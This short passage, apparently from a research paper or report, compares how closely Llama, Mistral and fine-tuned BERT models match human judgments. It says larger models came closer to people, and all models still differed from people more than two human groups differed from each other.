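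By this measure, the Llama and Mistral models were closer to people than a fine-tuned BERT was, and larger models were closer than smaller ones. All of them still differed from people considerably more than two groups of people differed from each other.
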